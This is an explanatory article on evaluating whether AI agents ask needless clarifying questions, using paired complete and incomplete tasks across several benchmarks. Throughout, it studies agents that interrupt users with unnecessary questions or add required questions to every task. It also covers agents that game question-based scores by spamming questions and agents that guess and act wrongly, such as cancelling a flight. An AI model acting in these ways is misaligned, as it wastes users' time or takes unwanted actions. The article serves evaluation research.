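# Fully specified control tasks for detecting unnecessary clarifying questions by AI agents

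## Complete tasks, incomplete tasks and the four possible outcomes

A fully specified control task is a test item that gives an AI agent everything it needs to do the job as intended. Evaluators use these tasks to test whether the agent asks the user questions anyway. They also include incomplete tasks, which lack some detail that the agent should notice and ask about. If every task were incomplete, evaluators could not distinguish an agent that always asks from one that asks only when it needs to.

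Someone types "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" to an agent with a weather tool whose only input is a location. The agent passes "Pittsburgh" to the tool and reports the result. Without the city, the request becomes "What is the weather?", which still clearly calls for the weather tool but doesn't give the location it needs. The example comes from *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, in which Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) made incomplete requests by manually removing details that the tools need from complete ones.

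### Agents, harnesses and simulated users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and uses the term for an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. The weather agent barely qualifies, since it has one tool and can do nothing worse than fetch the wrong forecast. Most of the agents that people test for asking behaviour edit code, move files or buy and return things, and a misunderstanding in those tasks does more harm.

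A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, the harness, gives it tools, assembles the context it reads, carries out its tool calls and feeds the results back. The harness also determines how the model can put a question to the user, if it can at all. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the point that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a harness and a model together. So a count of questions belongs to the combination, and the same model may ask more or less in different software. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took this seriously enough to run each of their five models in each of four harnesses. (Engineers also speak of an "evaluation harness", the machinery that runs the tests and grades them. That is a separate thing.)

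Keeping people on call to answer an agent's questions across thousands of test runs is expensive, so test designers use a simulated user, a second language model or a script that plays the person. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test for coding agents, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the simulated user. GPT-4o is given the full description of a software problem and replies only with what the description states. If asked for anything else, it says it doesn't have that information. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) likewise restricts its simulated user to a fixed set of facts for each task, so that it can supply a missing detail without giving away the solution. In the weather task, a simulated user would have one fact, "Pittsburgh", and would give it to an agent that asked for the location.

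Some tests, such as the one by Huang and colleagues, record that the agent asked but send no reply. This is enough if the aim is only to count which agents ask and when.

### What makes a task incomplete

A task can be incomplete because a detail is missing, as in "What is the weather?", or because its wording has several reasonable readings, as in "What is the weather in Portland?" The user might mean Oregon or Maine, and the tool may well return a forecast anyway because the location is filled in. This kind of ambiguity is easier to overlook than a missing detail. Wan and colleagues give the example "Return the shirt I bought last week", which is complete if the user bought one shirt but ambiguous if they bought three.

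Huang and colleagues combine this distinction with another, based on what the lost information specified: the goal of the task, the context needed to carry it out, or the constraints on what the agent may do. One of their tasks is to give an exact count of the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the agent is asked for a suitable summary instead. In the version with a missing goal, the request identifies the file but not what to produce. For a missing constraint, they delete a ban on reading certain material from a scheduling task, and the remaining request looks complete. An agent has little reason to suspect that a rule was removed, so it is less clear than in the weather case that a good agent would ask.

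No request specifies everything. The Pittsburgh question leaves open whether the user wants Celsius or Fahrenheit, and whether they care about this minute or the whole afternoon. It still counts as complete because an ordinary default gives the user what they wanted. Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat a coding task as incomplete when it lacks information an expert would need to produce a successful solution. By that standard, the request has to name the city but not the units, unless the user is going to paste the number into something that expects Celsius.

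Whether a task is complete also depends on what the agent can look up. If the harness gives the weather agent access to the user's phone location, "What is the weather?" no longer needs to say where. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) describe workplace equivalents in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, such as a purchasing agent that lacks a specification which may be in the records of earlier orders, or a coding agent unsure about intended behaviour that the existing tests settle. Completeness is therefore a property of the request together with the tools and the environment, so the same request can be complete for one agent and incomplete for another.

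With that in place the definitions are short:

- The **complete version** of a task gives the agent, in the request or somewhere it can reasonably look, everything needed to do the task as intended. No clarifying question is needed.
- The **incomplete version** is the same task after the test's author has removed a needed detail or made it ambiguous.
- A **pair** is the complete and incomplete versions of one task, with the same tools, environment and grading.

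One complete version can belong to several pairs. Treviño and colleagues have 575 complete requests and 599 incomplete ones, because removing either input from a request that supplies two makes it incomplete. Huang and colleagues pair each of their 48 complete tasks with six incomplete versions.

### Asking, proceeding and the four cells

A clarifying question asks the user for information needed to do the task, such as "Which city?" An agent that double-checks a tool's output or talks itself through a plan hasn't asked the user anything, and Huang and colleagues exclude both. They include requests for permission, such as "Shall I go ahead and delete these files?", which the narrower definition above leaves out. An agent may be right to ask for permission even when the instructions are complete.

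In Anthropic's sample of real sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 11% were for approval, and 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic says some of the agent's questions may be unnecessary. That is hard to check from usage records because they don't include whether the user's request was complete, whereas someone designing a test can decide this beforehand.

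An agent proceeds if it continues the task without asking a question. For the purpose of counting questions, this category combines two behaviours that *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that do online research, treats separately. An agent may notice the gap, state an assumption ("taking this to mean New York") and continue, or it may continue without showing that it noticed. Stating the assumption is plainly better because the user can catch a mistake, but this helps only if there is still time to undo it.

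Crossing the two versions with the two behaviours gives four cells:

| | The agent asks | The agent proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete version:** "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" | **False positive.** "Which city do you mean?" | **Correct go-ahead.** It looks up Pittsburgh. |
| **Incomplete version:** "What is the weather?" | **Needed question.** "Which city do you mean?" | **Missed question.** It picks a city and looks that up. |

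An agent can ask the same clarifying question in two of the four outcomes. The question is unnecessary when the task is complete but right when the task is incomplete, and its wording alone doesn't show which case applies.

The term "false positive" comes from diagnostic testing. Asking a question counts as a positive result, meaning that the agent has judged that something is missing, and a missed question is a false negative. Vijayvargiya and colleagues use both terms this way. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the documentation for developers who connect its models to tools, describes a missed question almost identical to the one in the table. If a weather tool requires a location and the user never names one, a model may fill in "New York, NY" without asking.

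If the agent guesses that the user is in New York, the run counts as a missed question even if the guess is right, because runs are sorted by what the agent did, and it guessed instead of asking. Wan and colleagues worry about this case, since an agent can ignore an unstated constraint and still happen to satisfy it, and a grader who looks only at the finished work will see nothing wrong. Likewise, an agent that proceeds with "Pittsburgh" on the complete version and then garbles the tool call has failed the task but hasn't asked a needless question, so the failure belongs in a different column of the results.

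Some behaviour doesn't fit the table well. Asked "What is the weather?", an agent might reply "Celsius or Fahrenheit?" The table counts this run as one with a needed question, although the agent still doesn't know the city, so a careful evaluation also has to look at individual questions. An agent that gives up doesn't fit either, because it has neither asked nor proceeded. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts both explicit refusals and requests for clarification as abstaining. This suits its subject, which is when agents should hold back from acting, but a count of questions would need to separate the two.

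### What each error costs

The harm from a missed question depends on what the agent does with its guess. A forecast for the wrong city does little harm beyond being a wrong answer. A coding agent that misreads what its user wanted may spend an hour building the wrong feature, which someone then has to review and throw away. When an agent's tools change things in the world, a wrong guess can lead to an action nobody wanted, such as returning the wrong shirt. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that cancels a flight before it notices that the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Asking at that point is too late, because the user has already lost the seat.

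A single false positive does less harm than a single false negative. Wang and colleagues model the problem mathematically, with separate penalties for the interruption, the time the person spends answering and each period the task stays unfinished. The interruption is a burden even if the agent finds the answer itself and withdraws the question before anyone replies. Delay is less certain, since an agent can sometimes work on other parts of the job while it waits. The weather agent can't, because it has nothing else to do.

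These problems get worse when one person supervises several agents. Wang and colleagues give the example of two copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working for the same developer. One is writing a daily sales report and has stopped to ask which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and has stopped to ask whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If the developer had specified the time zone in the request for the sales report, the first question would be a false positive. Answering it first would then make the checkout agent, which does need an answer, wait longer.

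*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking as a trade-off in which the agent accepts interruption and delay to reduce its uncertainty before it acts. This can be worthwhile when the task is incomplete, but in a complete task the user has already supplied the information, so asking causes interruption and delay without telling the agent anything new.

An evaluation can count unnecessary questions and failures to ask, but whoever is going to use the agent has to decide how much each error matters. A traveller would probably put up with several redundant questions to avoid one wrongly cancelled flight, but almost nobody would answer that many to avoid one wrong weather forecast.

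### The complete version as a control

A complete task is a control in an evaluation of clarifying questions. Nothing is missing from it, so when an agent asks for a missing detail, something else must have prompted the question, perhaps a habit of asking or a careless reading of the request. Chemists use the same kind of control when they try a new test for lead on water they know contains none. If the result is positive, the test is reacting to something other than lead.

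A paired control is the original, complete version of an incomplete task in the same test. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" is the paired control for "What is the weather?". An unpaired control is a complete task with no incomplete version in the test, such as "Convert 20 miles to kilometres" among the weather questions.

Liu and colleagues build pairs of complete and incomplete tasks that differ in exactly one of the request, the environment or the tools, usually by a single name or field. They attribute any difference in the agent's behaviour to that change. One run of each version is weak evidence for this, because a model can behave differently on two runs of the same task. Repeated runs or many pairs make the attribution more reliable.

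A complete task can serve as a control for unnecessary questions only if the agent is allowed to ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues use complete tasks in two experiments. In one, the agents cannot contact the user, and the complete tasks measure how well each coding agent performs when it has all the information. In the other, the agent receives either the complete or the shortened description of the problem and is told that it may ask questions. A complete task can produce a false positive, meaning an unnecessary question, only in the second experiment.

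## Why a test without complete tasks rewards an agent that always asks

Suppose an evaluator writes a hundred weather requests, deletes the city from each one, and tests two agents only on the incomplete versions. The first agent always asks "Which city?", whatever the user typed. The second reads the request and asks only if it notices that the city is missing, which it fails to do five times. Recall, the share of incomplete tasks on which an agent asks, is 100% for the first agent and 95% for the second, even though most people would rather use the second.

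The other scores don't penalise the first agent for always asking either. The test has no complete tasks, so nobody can compute a false-positive rate. Precision is the share of runs with a question that were on incomplete tasks. Both agents score 100%, as would any agent that asked even once, because every task is incomplete. Task success favours the first agent, because the simulated user tells it the city every time, while the second agent has to guess in the five cases it overlooked. On this test, an agent that reads the request can at best tie with one that always asks.

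Getting missing facts from the user can greatly improve an agent's results. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that run errands in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of the tasks when the simulated user refused to answer questions, 41.8% when the user answered them, and 78.1% when the agent had all the answers from the start. The 41.8% figure is slightly stricter because it also requires the agent to have asked everything necessary. An agent that asks on every task can therefore raise its score considerably, and if every task lacks something, the habit does very little to lower it.

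Asking blindly works less well when the gap is hard to find. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hides gaps that an agent runs into only after it has started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the text of the database tasks but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Hiding gaps this way catches an agent that asks without looking, but not one that looks around properly and then asks something on every task, whether or not it found a gap.

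If the test also includes the hundred original weather requests, the first agent asks "Which city?" a hundred more times, even though every request names one. The second agent might ask twice. Their false-positive rates are then 100% and 2%, and the ranking reverses. A later section describes measured results for coding agents that show the same reversal.

A test with only complete tasks has the opposite fault. None of its tasks requires a question, so an agent that never asks gets a perfect false-positive rate, and the test doesn't show what the agent does when information is missing. Trinh and colleagues make this complaint about most coding benchmarks, which supply full instructions and score only the finished work. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, found that OpenAI's o3-mini never asked the expected question about an unclear request unless they prompted it to ask.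 On a test with only complete tasks, not asking would have looked like excellent judgement.

### An early penalty for needless questions

*CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) included both clear and ambiguous trivia questions. It had 200 pairs, each with a clear question, such as "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?", and an ambiguous version made from it, such as "Where in England was she born?" A simulated user answered clarifying questions using the clear version.

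The CLAM study compared four systems, all running on text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. One answered without asking, one was instructed to ask if the user's question was ambiguous, and one always asked. The fourth, CLAM, used a handful of examples to judge whether the question was ambiguous, and asked only if it was.

A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. If the question was clear and the system asked anyway, Kuhn and colleagues multiplied the score by 0.8. They call that number arbitrary, and they tried others:

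| System | No penalty | Multiplied by 0.8 | Multiplied by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply answers | 34.25 | 34.25 | 34.25 |
| Told to ask if ambiguous | 37.50 | 37.50 | 37.50 |
| Always asks | 53.50 | 48.25 | 40.37 |
| CLAM | 54.75 | 54.40 | 53.88 |

Without the penalty, always asking scores almost as well as asking selectively. The penalty widens the gap, and the size of each system's drop in score shows how often it asked needlessly and then answered correctly. Of the 400 questions, this works out to 105 clear questions for the system that always asks and 7 for CLAM.

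The scoring method also fails to penalize some needless clarifying questions. Asking one about a clear question halves the score for the answer, but a wrong answer already scores zero. The system that always asks did so on all 200 clear questions and answered 95 of them wrongly, so those 95 needless clarifying questions did not lower its score. Simply counting the clarifying questions asked on clear items would have caught them.

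The penalty also leaves open how bad a needless question is. Even with a multiplier of 0.5, a system that always asks scores higher than one that never asks, and the multiplier would have to fall below about 0.27 to reverse that. Someone who minds interruptions very much might choose a number that low, but the data can't determine the right value. The clear questions do show that one system can tell them from unclear ones and the other can't. Kuhn and colleagues measured this ability separately, with a score on which 1 is perfect discrimination and 0.5 is chance. Always asking scored 0.5, and never asking scored about the same.

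### Benchmarks that leave complete tasks out of the question scores

Several later benchmarks for agents went without this comparison. They have other ways to discourage needless questions, and some of these are quite good.

In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues took 300 tasks, half software engineering and half database queries, and had annotators put three to five gaps into each. One task is to count "quick pit stops", without a definition of "quick". The agent has a tool for asking a human, but a language model answers the questions. It compares each question with a list of the task's gaps and returns either the missing fact or the words "irrelevant question".

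The researchers in the study also ran every task with all the missing facts supplied, and the four main models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks that way. They use those runs to show that the tasks are feasible and report only how many the models solved, while the question scores come from tasks with missing facts.

Instead of controls, they use Ask-F1, a score that combines the share of gaps an agent asked about with the share of its questions that addressed a gap. (A later section gives the formula.) In their example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and finds four of them. It found 80% of what was missing, but only 8% of its questions were useful, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. They say this prevents "gaming through question spam", and it does work against that kind of gaming. They also say that no earlier metric penalised over-asking, but CLAM has one that does.

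An agent that asks a good question about each of a task's four gaps deserves its score of 100%. But because every task in the set has gaps, the score doesn't measure whether the agent would also ask four questions about a task with none.

The omission matters more when the same tasks serve as training data. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each that didn't or was a repeat, and a final bonus for the share of gaps found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, but its training had included no tasks where it was best to ask nothing. The small penalty may also teach the model to ask fewer questions on complete tasks, but measuring that would require complete tasks.

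Chen and colleagues made the 516 tasks in AppWorld-UL by altering complete ones. They removed a detail from some, made some impossible, and changed some so that the agent needs approval before it acts. They describe all the tasks as requiring an exchange with the user, but at least one of their printed examples doesn't require one. In that example, the user wants a coffee maker for no more than $170, suitable ones are available, and according to the task's notes, the agent doesn't need to ask for confirmation. If it asks anyway, the simulated user tells it that it didn't have to.

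That one task is effectively a complete task, but the main score wouldn't penalize a needless question on it. The score only requires the agent to do the job and ask everything on the list of necessary questions. Chen and colleagues give a decent reason for not penalizing extra questions. Their tasks often have several valid solutions, so an agent may reasonably ask about something that isn't on the list, and nobody could list every reasonable question in advance.

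The study discourages needless questions in other ways. The simulated user deflects them with a reply like "decide it yourself". The study also reports the share of each agent's questions that were on the list, how far the number of questions was above or below the number needed, and how success relates to the number of exchanges. Agents that asked more did not reliably do better. All of this helps identify an agent that pesters people. But the number of questions needed is almost never zero, so an agent that always asks exactly one question looks ideal on every task with one gap.

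The agents' instructions make this problem worse. They tell the agent to ask for help instead of making assumptions, and to ask whenever it finds several ways to do the task and can't tell which is right. This may well cause needless questions on complete tasks. The researchers already had the complete tasks, because they had started from them. They report that GPT-5.5 completed 85.3% of them, but not how many questions it asked in those runs.

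NoisyToolBench, the test in *Learning to Ask*, is the clearest example. Wang, Shi and colleagues took 200 clear requests to agents with tools and altered every one by removing a detail, making a reference ambiguous, introducing an error or asking for something the tools can't do. They state that the data contains only unclear instructions. An agent that always asks has some trouble with the fourth kind, because it should tell the user that the job is impossible. But even those requests don't test whether the agent can carry out a clear request without asking questions.

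The study instead counts redundant questions, meaning those that repeat an earlier question or don't resemble the expected one. With a prompt that encourages asking, GPT-4 averaged between 0.16 and 0.74 redundant questions per task across the first three kinds of fault, depending on the kind and on how it planned its steps. Gemini 1.5, in one set-up, averaged 9.08 on ambiguous references. So the count can identify an agent that asks many redundant questions. But the study reports it only for agents given the encouraging prompt, so we can't tell how many of those questions the prompt caused.

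Wang, Shi and colleagues were concerned about clear requests, so they tested their prompt on 200 of them. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 54% to 51% and Claude 3.5's rose from 60% to 64%, and they conclude that the prompt does no harm. That seems fair for task success. But an agent that asked a pointless question on each of the 200 requests and then did the task would have had the same success rate. The researchers leave a mixture of clear and unclear instructions to future work.

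### What question-level precision can show

The closest substitute for a control is question-level precision, the share of an agent's questions that target missing information. It is one of the two components of Ask-F1, and Chen and colleagues report it alongside their main score, with values between 48% and 69%.

Checking whether each question is about missing information is a good way to catch badly aimed questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users with different personalities reworded 74 web tasks, often leaving out details. Across nine models, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. The other 76% weren't all useless, since an agent might sensibly check before it sends an email or ask about a preference that the original task never settled. But a simple count of runs with a question would not have shown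 how few questions were about the missing requirements.

Precision is much worse at showing how readily an agent asks. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex had a precision of 55% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 54%. But GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per task and found 14% of the gaps, while Claude asked four or five and found 61%. It would be hard to guess from their precision which agent would interrupt more often on complete tasks.

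*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to including controls. Its agents operate a simulated phone and have a log of 3,051 of the user's past actions on it. An agent asked to book the user's usual restaurant can find the restaurant in the log, but it has to ask how many people are coming. Of the 130 tasks, 58.5% require at least one detail that only the user can supply. In the other 54 or so, the log supplies every detail the request leaves out, so they count as complete tasks.

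Precision in iPrefBench ranged from 60% to 77%, and an unnecessary question on any of the 54 complete tasks would lower it. This is an improvement on a test where every task is missing information. But Ning and colleagues calculate precision over all 130 tasks together, so an extra question on a task that needed clarification counts the same as a question on a task that needed none.

In one experiment, the agent looked for unresolved details and asked about them before starting work. With this added step, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85.0% of the details that only the user knew, up from 25.7%, and its task success rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. Its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. Together, these figures mean that it made nearly seven times as many unneeded requests as before. Pooled precision is the same whether those requests went to users the agent had to interrupt anyway or to users who had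 left nothing to ask about. The step may be well worth having in the first case, but a developer might want to reconsider it in the second.

### An agent with perfect precision that always asks

A reasonable defence of the substitutes is that an agent with a habit of asking will also show it on incomplete tasks, by asking about more than is missing. That's probably often true. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task when there were about four gaps, and only 36% of its questions addressed one. It would be surprising if such an agent asked nothing on complete tasks.

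Low precision is a reason to suspect that an agent asks needless questions, but high precision on incomplete tasks doesn't rule this out, because those tasks give the agent something sensible to ask about.

Suppose an agent books restaurant tables with a tool that requires a restaurant, a time and the number of people. After complaints about wrong bookings, the developer tells the agent to ask the user exactly one question before every booking, and the agent always picks the most useful one it can. The evaluator first gives it 20 requests, each with one of the three details removed, and each time the agent asks for the missing detail. The evaluator then gives it the 20 original requests, which are complete. The agent still has to ask something, so it asks whether the user would like to sit indoors or outdoors, even though the booking tool has no field for that.

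Here it is next to an agent that asks only when a detail is missing:

| | Always asks one question | Asks only when a detail is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **20 incomplete requests** | | |
| Missing details it asked for | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Questions that were on target | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Redundant or deflected questions | 0 | 0 |
| **20 complete requests** | | |
| Runs with a question | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

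On the incomplete requests, every substitute measure gives the two agents the same result. Both score an Ask-F1 of 100%, ask no redundant questions, and ask exactly as many questions as there are gaps. Only the last row separates them, and it can't be derived from the first 20 requests, however carefully they are scored.

Pooling all 40 requests would lower the first agent's question-level precision to 50%, so precision can reveal the problem once the set includes complete requests. But precision depends on the share of requests that are complete. With 5 complete requests instead of 20, the same agent's precision would be 80%, higher than any model achieved in iPrefBench. Its false-positive rate would be 100% in both cases.

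Real agents don't usually have such a rigid rule, but Li and colleagues tested one by rerunning GPT-6 Astra on PersonaCUABench and requiring it to ask at least one question before it acted. On the users' own versions of the requests, average task completion fell only slightly, from 0.434 to 0.421. On the original, full instructions, completion of tasks such as ordering food or sending an email fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user answered the unneeded questions with constraints that weren't in the instructions. That is a difference of four tasks out of 36 with a single model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A test that used only the users' own versions would not have shown this drop.

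## Writing the complete and incomplete versions of each task

The easiest way to make a pair is to start with a complete task and remove a detail. The original supplies the expected result for both versions, and the removed detail becomes the simulated user's answer. Starting from a real incomplete request is harder, because someone has to work out what its author wanted. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had real GitHub issues that reviewers had marked as incomplete, but didn't test agents on them because the issues had no verified complete versions for comparison.

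### From one coding task to a pair

Here is an invented coding task. An online shop keeps its Python code in a repository, and a developer there writes to the agent:

> Add a function `purge_inactive()` to `accounts/cleanup.py` that deletes every account whose owner hasn't logged in for 18 months. Skip accounts with an unpaid invoice. The nightly scheduler will call it with no arguments. The legal team asked for this in March.

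This task is a good starting point because a program can check the result. Hidden tests run the function on made-up accounts. The function should remove an account idle for 19 months, unless it has an unpaid invoice, and keep one idle for 17 months. No test account has been idle for close to 18 months, so it doesn't matter exactly how the agent counts a month. The agent writes the function but never runs it on real accounts, so it has no reason to ask for permission to delete anything.

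The next step is to list the facts that the result depends on and where the agent can find them. The repository shows how to delete an account, where the last login date is stored and which invoices are unpaid. It also shows that signing up counts as a login, so every account has a last login date. The other facts are only in the request: the file, the function's name, its lack of arguments, the 18-month period and the exception for unpaid invoices.

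Not all of these are worth removing. Without the function's name the hidden tests would fail, but the developer would probably accept any sensible name. Without the exception for unpaid invoices the request still looks complete, so an agent would have little reason to ask. The 18 months is the best candidate. The agent can't write the function without choosing a period, there is no obvious default, and the developer knows the answer. The incomplete version is then:

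> Add a function `purge_inactive()` to `accounts/cleanup.py` that deletes every account whose owner has stopped logging in. Skip accounts with an unpaid invoice. The nightly scheduler will call it with no arguments. The legal team asked for this in March.

The evaluator also has to search the repository for anything that reveals the period, such as a privacy policy or an old settings file, and delete it from both versions.

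Removing one fact at a time is simplest. Wan and colleagues point out that one answer can make another missing fact irrelevant, so an agent may need to ask fewer questions than there are missing facts.

Both versions must have the same tools, environment, grading, time limit and instruction that lets the agent ask questions. If only the incomplete version included "ask if anything is unclear", the agent might ask more often because of that instruction rather than the missing information. The simulated user also knows the same facts in both versions, so it would answer "18 months" even if the agent had already read it.

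### How five benchmarks removed the information

Five of the benchmarks from the earlier sections started from complete tasks, but they changed very different amounts of text:

| Benchmark | How it makes the altered version | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-TALMs (Treviño and colleagues) | A person deletes a detail that a tool needs as input | 599 |
| Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | A language model replaces a GitHub issue with a vague summary | 500 |
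| AM-Bench (Huang and colleagues) | A language model blurs or removes the goal, context or constraints, and the researchers review the result | 288 |
| AgentAbstain (Liu and colleagues) | A language model makes one change to the request, the environment or the tools | 263 |
| EA-Bench (Wan and colleagues) | A graph of the task's steps shows where to hide, contradict or add information | 169 |

Deleting a tool's input is the simplest of these methods. The tool's definition lists the inputs it needs, so the person making the edit knows what to look for and exactly what was removed. But the method only covers facts that fit into an input field, such as a city or a date. It would not cover most of what a developer might leave out of a bug report.

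A tool may also need an input that the user doesn't much care about. Treviño and colleagues found that on 13% to 33% of the incomplete requests, depending on the model, the model declared that it had enough information and then passed anyway. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses, and in others the missing detail may not have mattered. The grading could also have contributed, because GPT-4o judged whether the response solved "the initial user query". If it saw only "What is the weather?", it might have accepted a forecast for any city. Grading both versions against the complete request avoids this problem.

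Summarizing a task changes far more of it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe each issue so abstractly that a coding agent would understand the general problem but couldn't solve it. The summaries kept, on average, 18% of the original words and 8.5% of the named entities. This is a quick way to get 500 pairs from an existing benchmark, and the original software tests still work. It also suits their experiments on how well agents recover when a lot of information is missing. For the shop's task, such a summary might be "Unused accounts should be cleaned up automatically."

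The summary differs from the original in many ways at once. If an agent asks a question about the summary but not about the original, it could be reacting to any of the missing facts, or to the lack of code and error messages. The researchers also added hints from the developers' discussion of the issue to the complete versions, to widen the gap in knowledge. This breaks the rule about keeping everything else the same. It would have been cleaner to leave out the hints, or to put back into the summary everything except one necessary fact.

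Huang and colleagues took more care to keep agents from finding the removed information elsewhere. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol written instructions to draft the six incomplete versions of each task and to compare the request with the tools' names, descriptions, outputs and error messages. Otherwise, an agent whose request omits the required output format might find it in a tool's description. They also kept notes on every edit, stored outside the agent's workspace. Because they treated the goal, context and constraints separately, an evaluator can see which kind of missing information makes an agent ask.

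Their examples show how hard it is to change only one thing between versions. In one task, the agent turns sales records into a summary and a report. The complete request limits the agent to the authoritative data and includes a sample submission with totals for three regions and a grand total of 2,200. If those are the real totals, the complete version reveals part of the answer as well as the format. Both incomplete versions about context omit the sample but keep a tool called `task_read_primary_data`, whose name hints at the right source.

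The scheduling task with the deleted ban has a more serious problem: it also has an added instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which includes the protected material. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this extra encouragement. Across all the tasks with a missing constraint, only 4.7% of runs respected the original rules. It isn't clear how much of this low rate comes from leaving out the rules and how much from edits like this one. For a test of clarifying questions, it would be better to delete the ban and add nothing.

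Liu and colleagues are the strictest, making only one change per pair. In one pair, the complete request asks for "the boarding pass email for booking STN-48291". The incomplete version drops the code, and the inbox holds several plausible emails. The deletion is small and well chosen, but it leaves the odd phrase "the boarding pass email for booking in my Gmail", and an agent might notice the clumsy wording before it notices the missing code.

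GPT-5.4 writes the pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks them, so the researchers can automatically produce new pairs when old ones leak into training data. But only 69 of the 263 pairs involve a missing or ambiguous detail in the request. The others involve contradictions, risky actions, or missing or broken tools. In those cases the agent should sometimes report a problem rather than ask a question, so an evaluator interested in clarifying questions would have to select the relevant pairs.

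None of these editing methods guarantees that the deleted fact was necessary. To check this, Wan and colleagues draw a graph of each task. Its points are operations and intermediate results, and its arrows show which depend on which. The graph helps them find facts that affect the final result, and they then ask whether changing each fact would change the right decision. In the shop's task, the 18-month period is necessary because changing it to 12 months would change which accounts should be deleted. The month in the task's last sentence isn't, because changing March to April would make no difference.

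This method gives a better reason for each deletion than an editor's intuition, and it works for tasks with as many as 30 steps. It is also laborious. Of 792 candidate versions, 232 were kept, including the 63 complete originals. The graph also describes only one way to do the task, so an agent that takes another route might need a fact the graph leaves out or not need one it includes.

### When length or style gives the answer away

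Suppose every complete request in a test is 300 words long and every incomplete one is 40. An agent that asks a clarifying question whenever a request is short would get a perfect score without noticing any missing facts. It would then annoy its users by asking about short requests that are complete, such as "Rename `colour` to `color` in `theme.py`". The test wouldn't detect this problem because it has no requests of that kind.

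Individual words can also reveal that a task is incomplete. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) includes a test called ALFWorld-Clarification, which gives an agent household chores in a text-based simulation. One complete chore is "put a clean mug on the desk". To make a chore incomplete, Matsnev removes the object or the destination, which produces requests such as "put something in container" or "put a mug somewhere". An agent could do very well by asking a question whenever it saw "something" or "somewhere". This is a reasonable response to those words, since they do show that a detail is missing, but real users rarely mark their omissions so clearly.

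The summaries of GitHub issues have the same weakness on a larger scale. Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked how realistic the summaries were by comparing them with the real issues that reviewers had marked as incomplete, using a method that describes in words how two collections of text differ. The real issues contained more code, error messages, file references, links and information about how to reproduce the problem, as well as more unfinished sentences and thinking aloud. No feature was more common in the summaries.

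A real incomplete issue can be long and technical and still lack essential information. One example from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, an issue from the web framework Django, names the command, option and functions involved in a problem with printed output, and links to an earlier discussion. An agent that had learned to treat code and detail as signs of completeness might start work on it immediately. Other real issues are as bare as the summaries. A request to the maths library SymPy contains little more than the statement that ASCII printing for singularity functions "is needed". Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the summaries' lack of links and conversational style may not affect performance much, since their agents can't open links. That is reasonable when measuring whether an agent can fix the bug, but style could still influence whether it decides to ask, even if the style contains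 no useful information.

Agents don't always use an available shortcut. Most of the models in that study couldn't reliably tell the summaries from the originals, even though the two looked very different (a later section gives the results). Their failures are still informative, but the successes are harder to interpret, because an agent that asked questions only about the summaries may have noticed missing facts or just missing detail.

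The requests from Liu and colleagues average 308 characters in the complete versions and 310 in the others. This similarity is only partly reassuring, because the averages include 131 pairs in which the request stays the same and only the environment or the tools change. They also mix pairs that lose a detail with pairs that gain a contradictory or dangerous instruction. An evaluator should compare lengths within the pairs that have a missing detail, where the incomplete version will usually be shorter.

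### Ways to remove the shortcut

Some of the following remedies are proposals, and others adapt what the benchmarks already do.

One proposal is to delete something irrelevant from the complete version. In the shop's task, replacing "hasn't logged in for 18 months" with "has stopped logging in" saves two words. Cutting "in March" from the complete version saves two words as well:

> Add a function `purge_inactive()` to `accounts/cleanup.py` that deletes every account whose owner hasn't logged in for 18 months. Skip accounts with an unpaid invoice. The nightly scheduler will call it with no arguments. The legal team asked for this.

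If an agent asks about the period in the incomplete version but asks nothing in this complete version, the difference can't be due to length. The evaluator can also keep the original complete version and check that the agent treats both complete versions alike.

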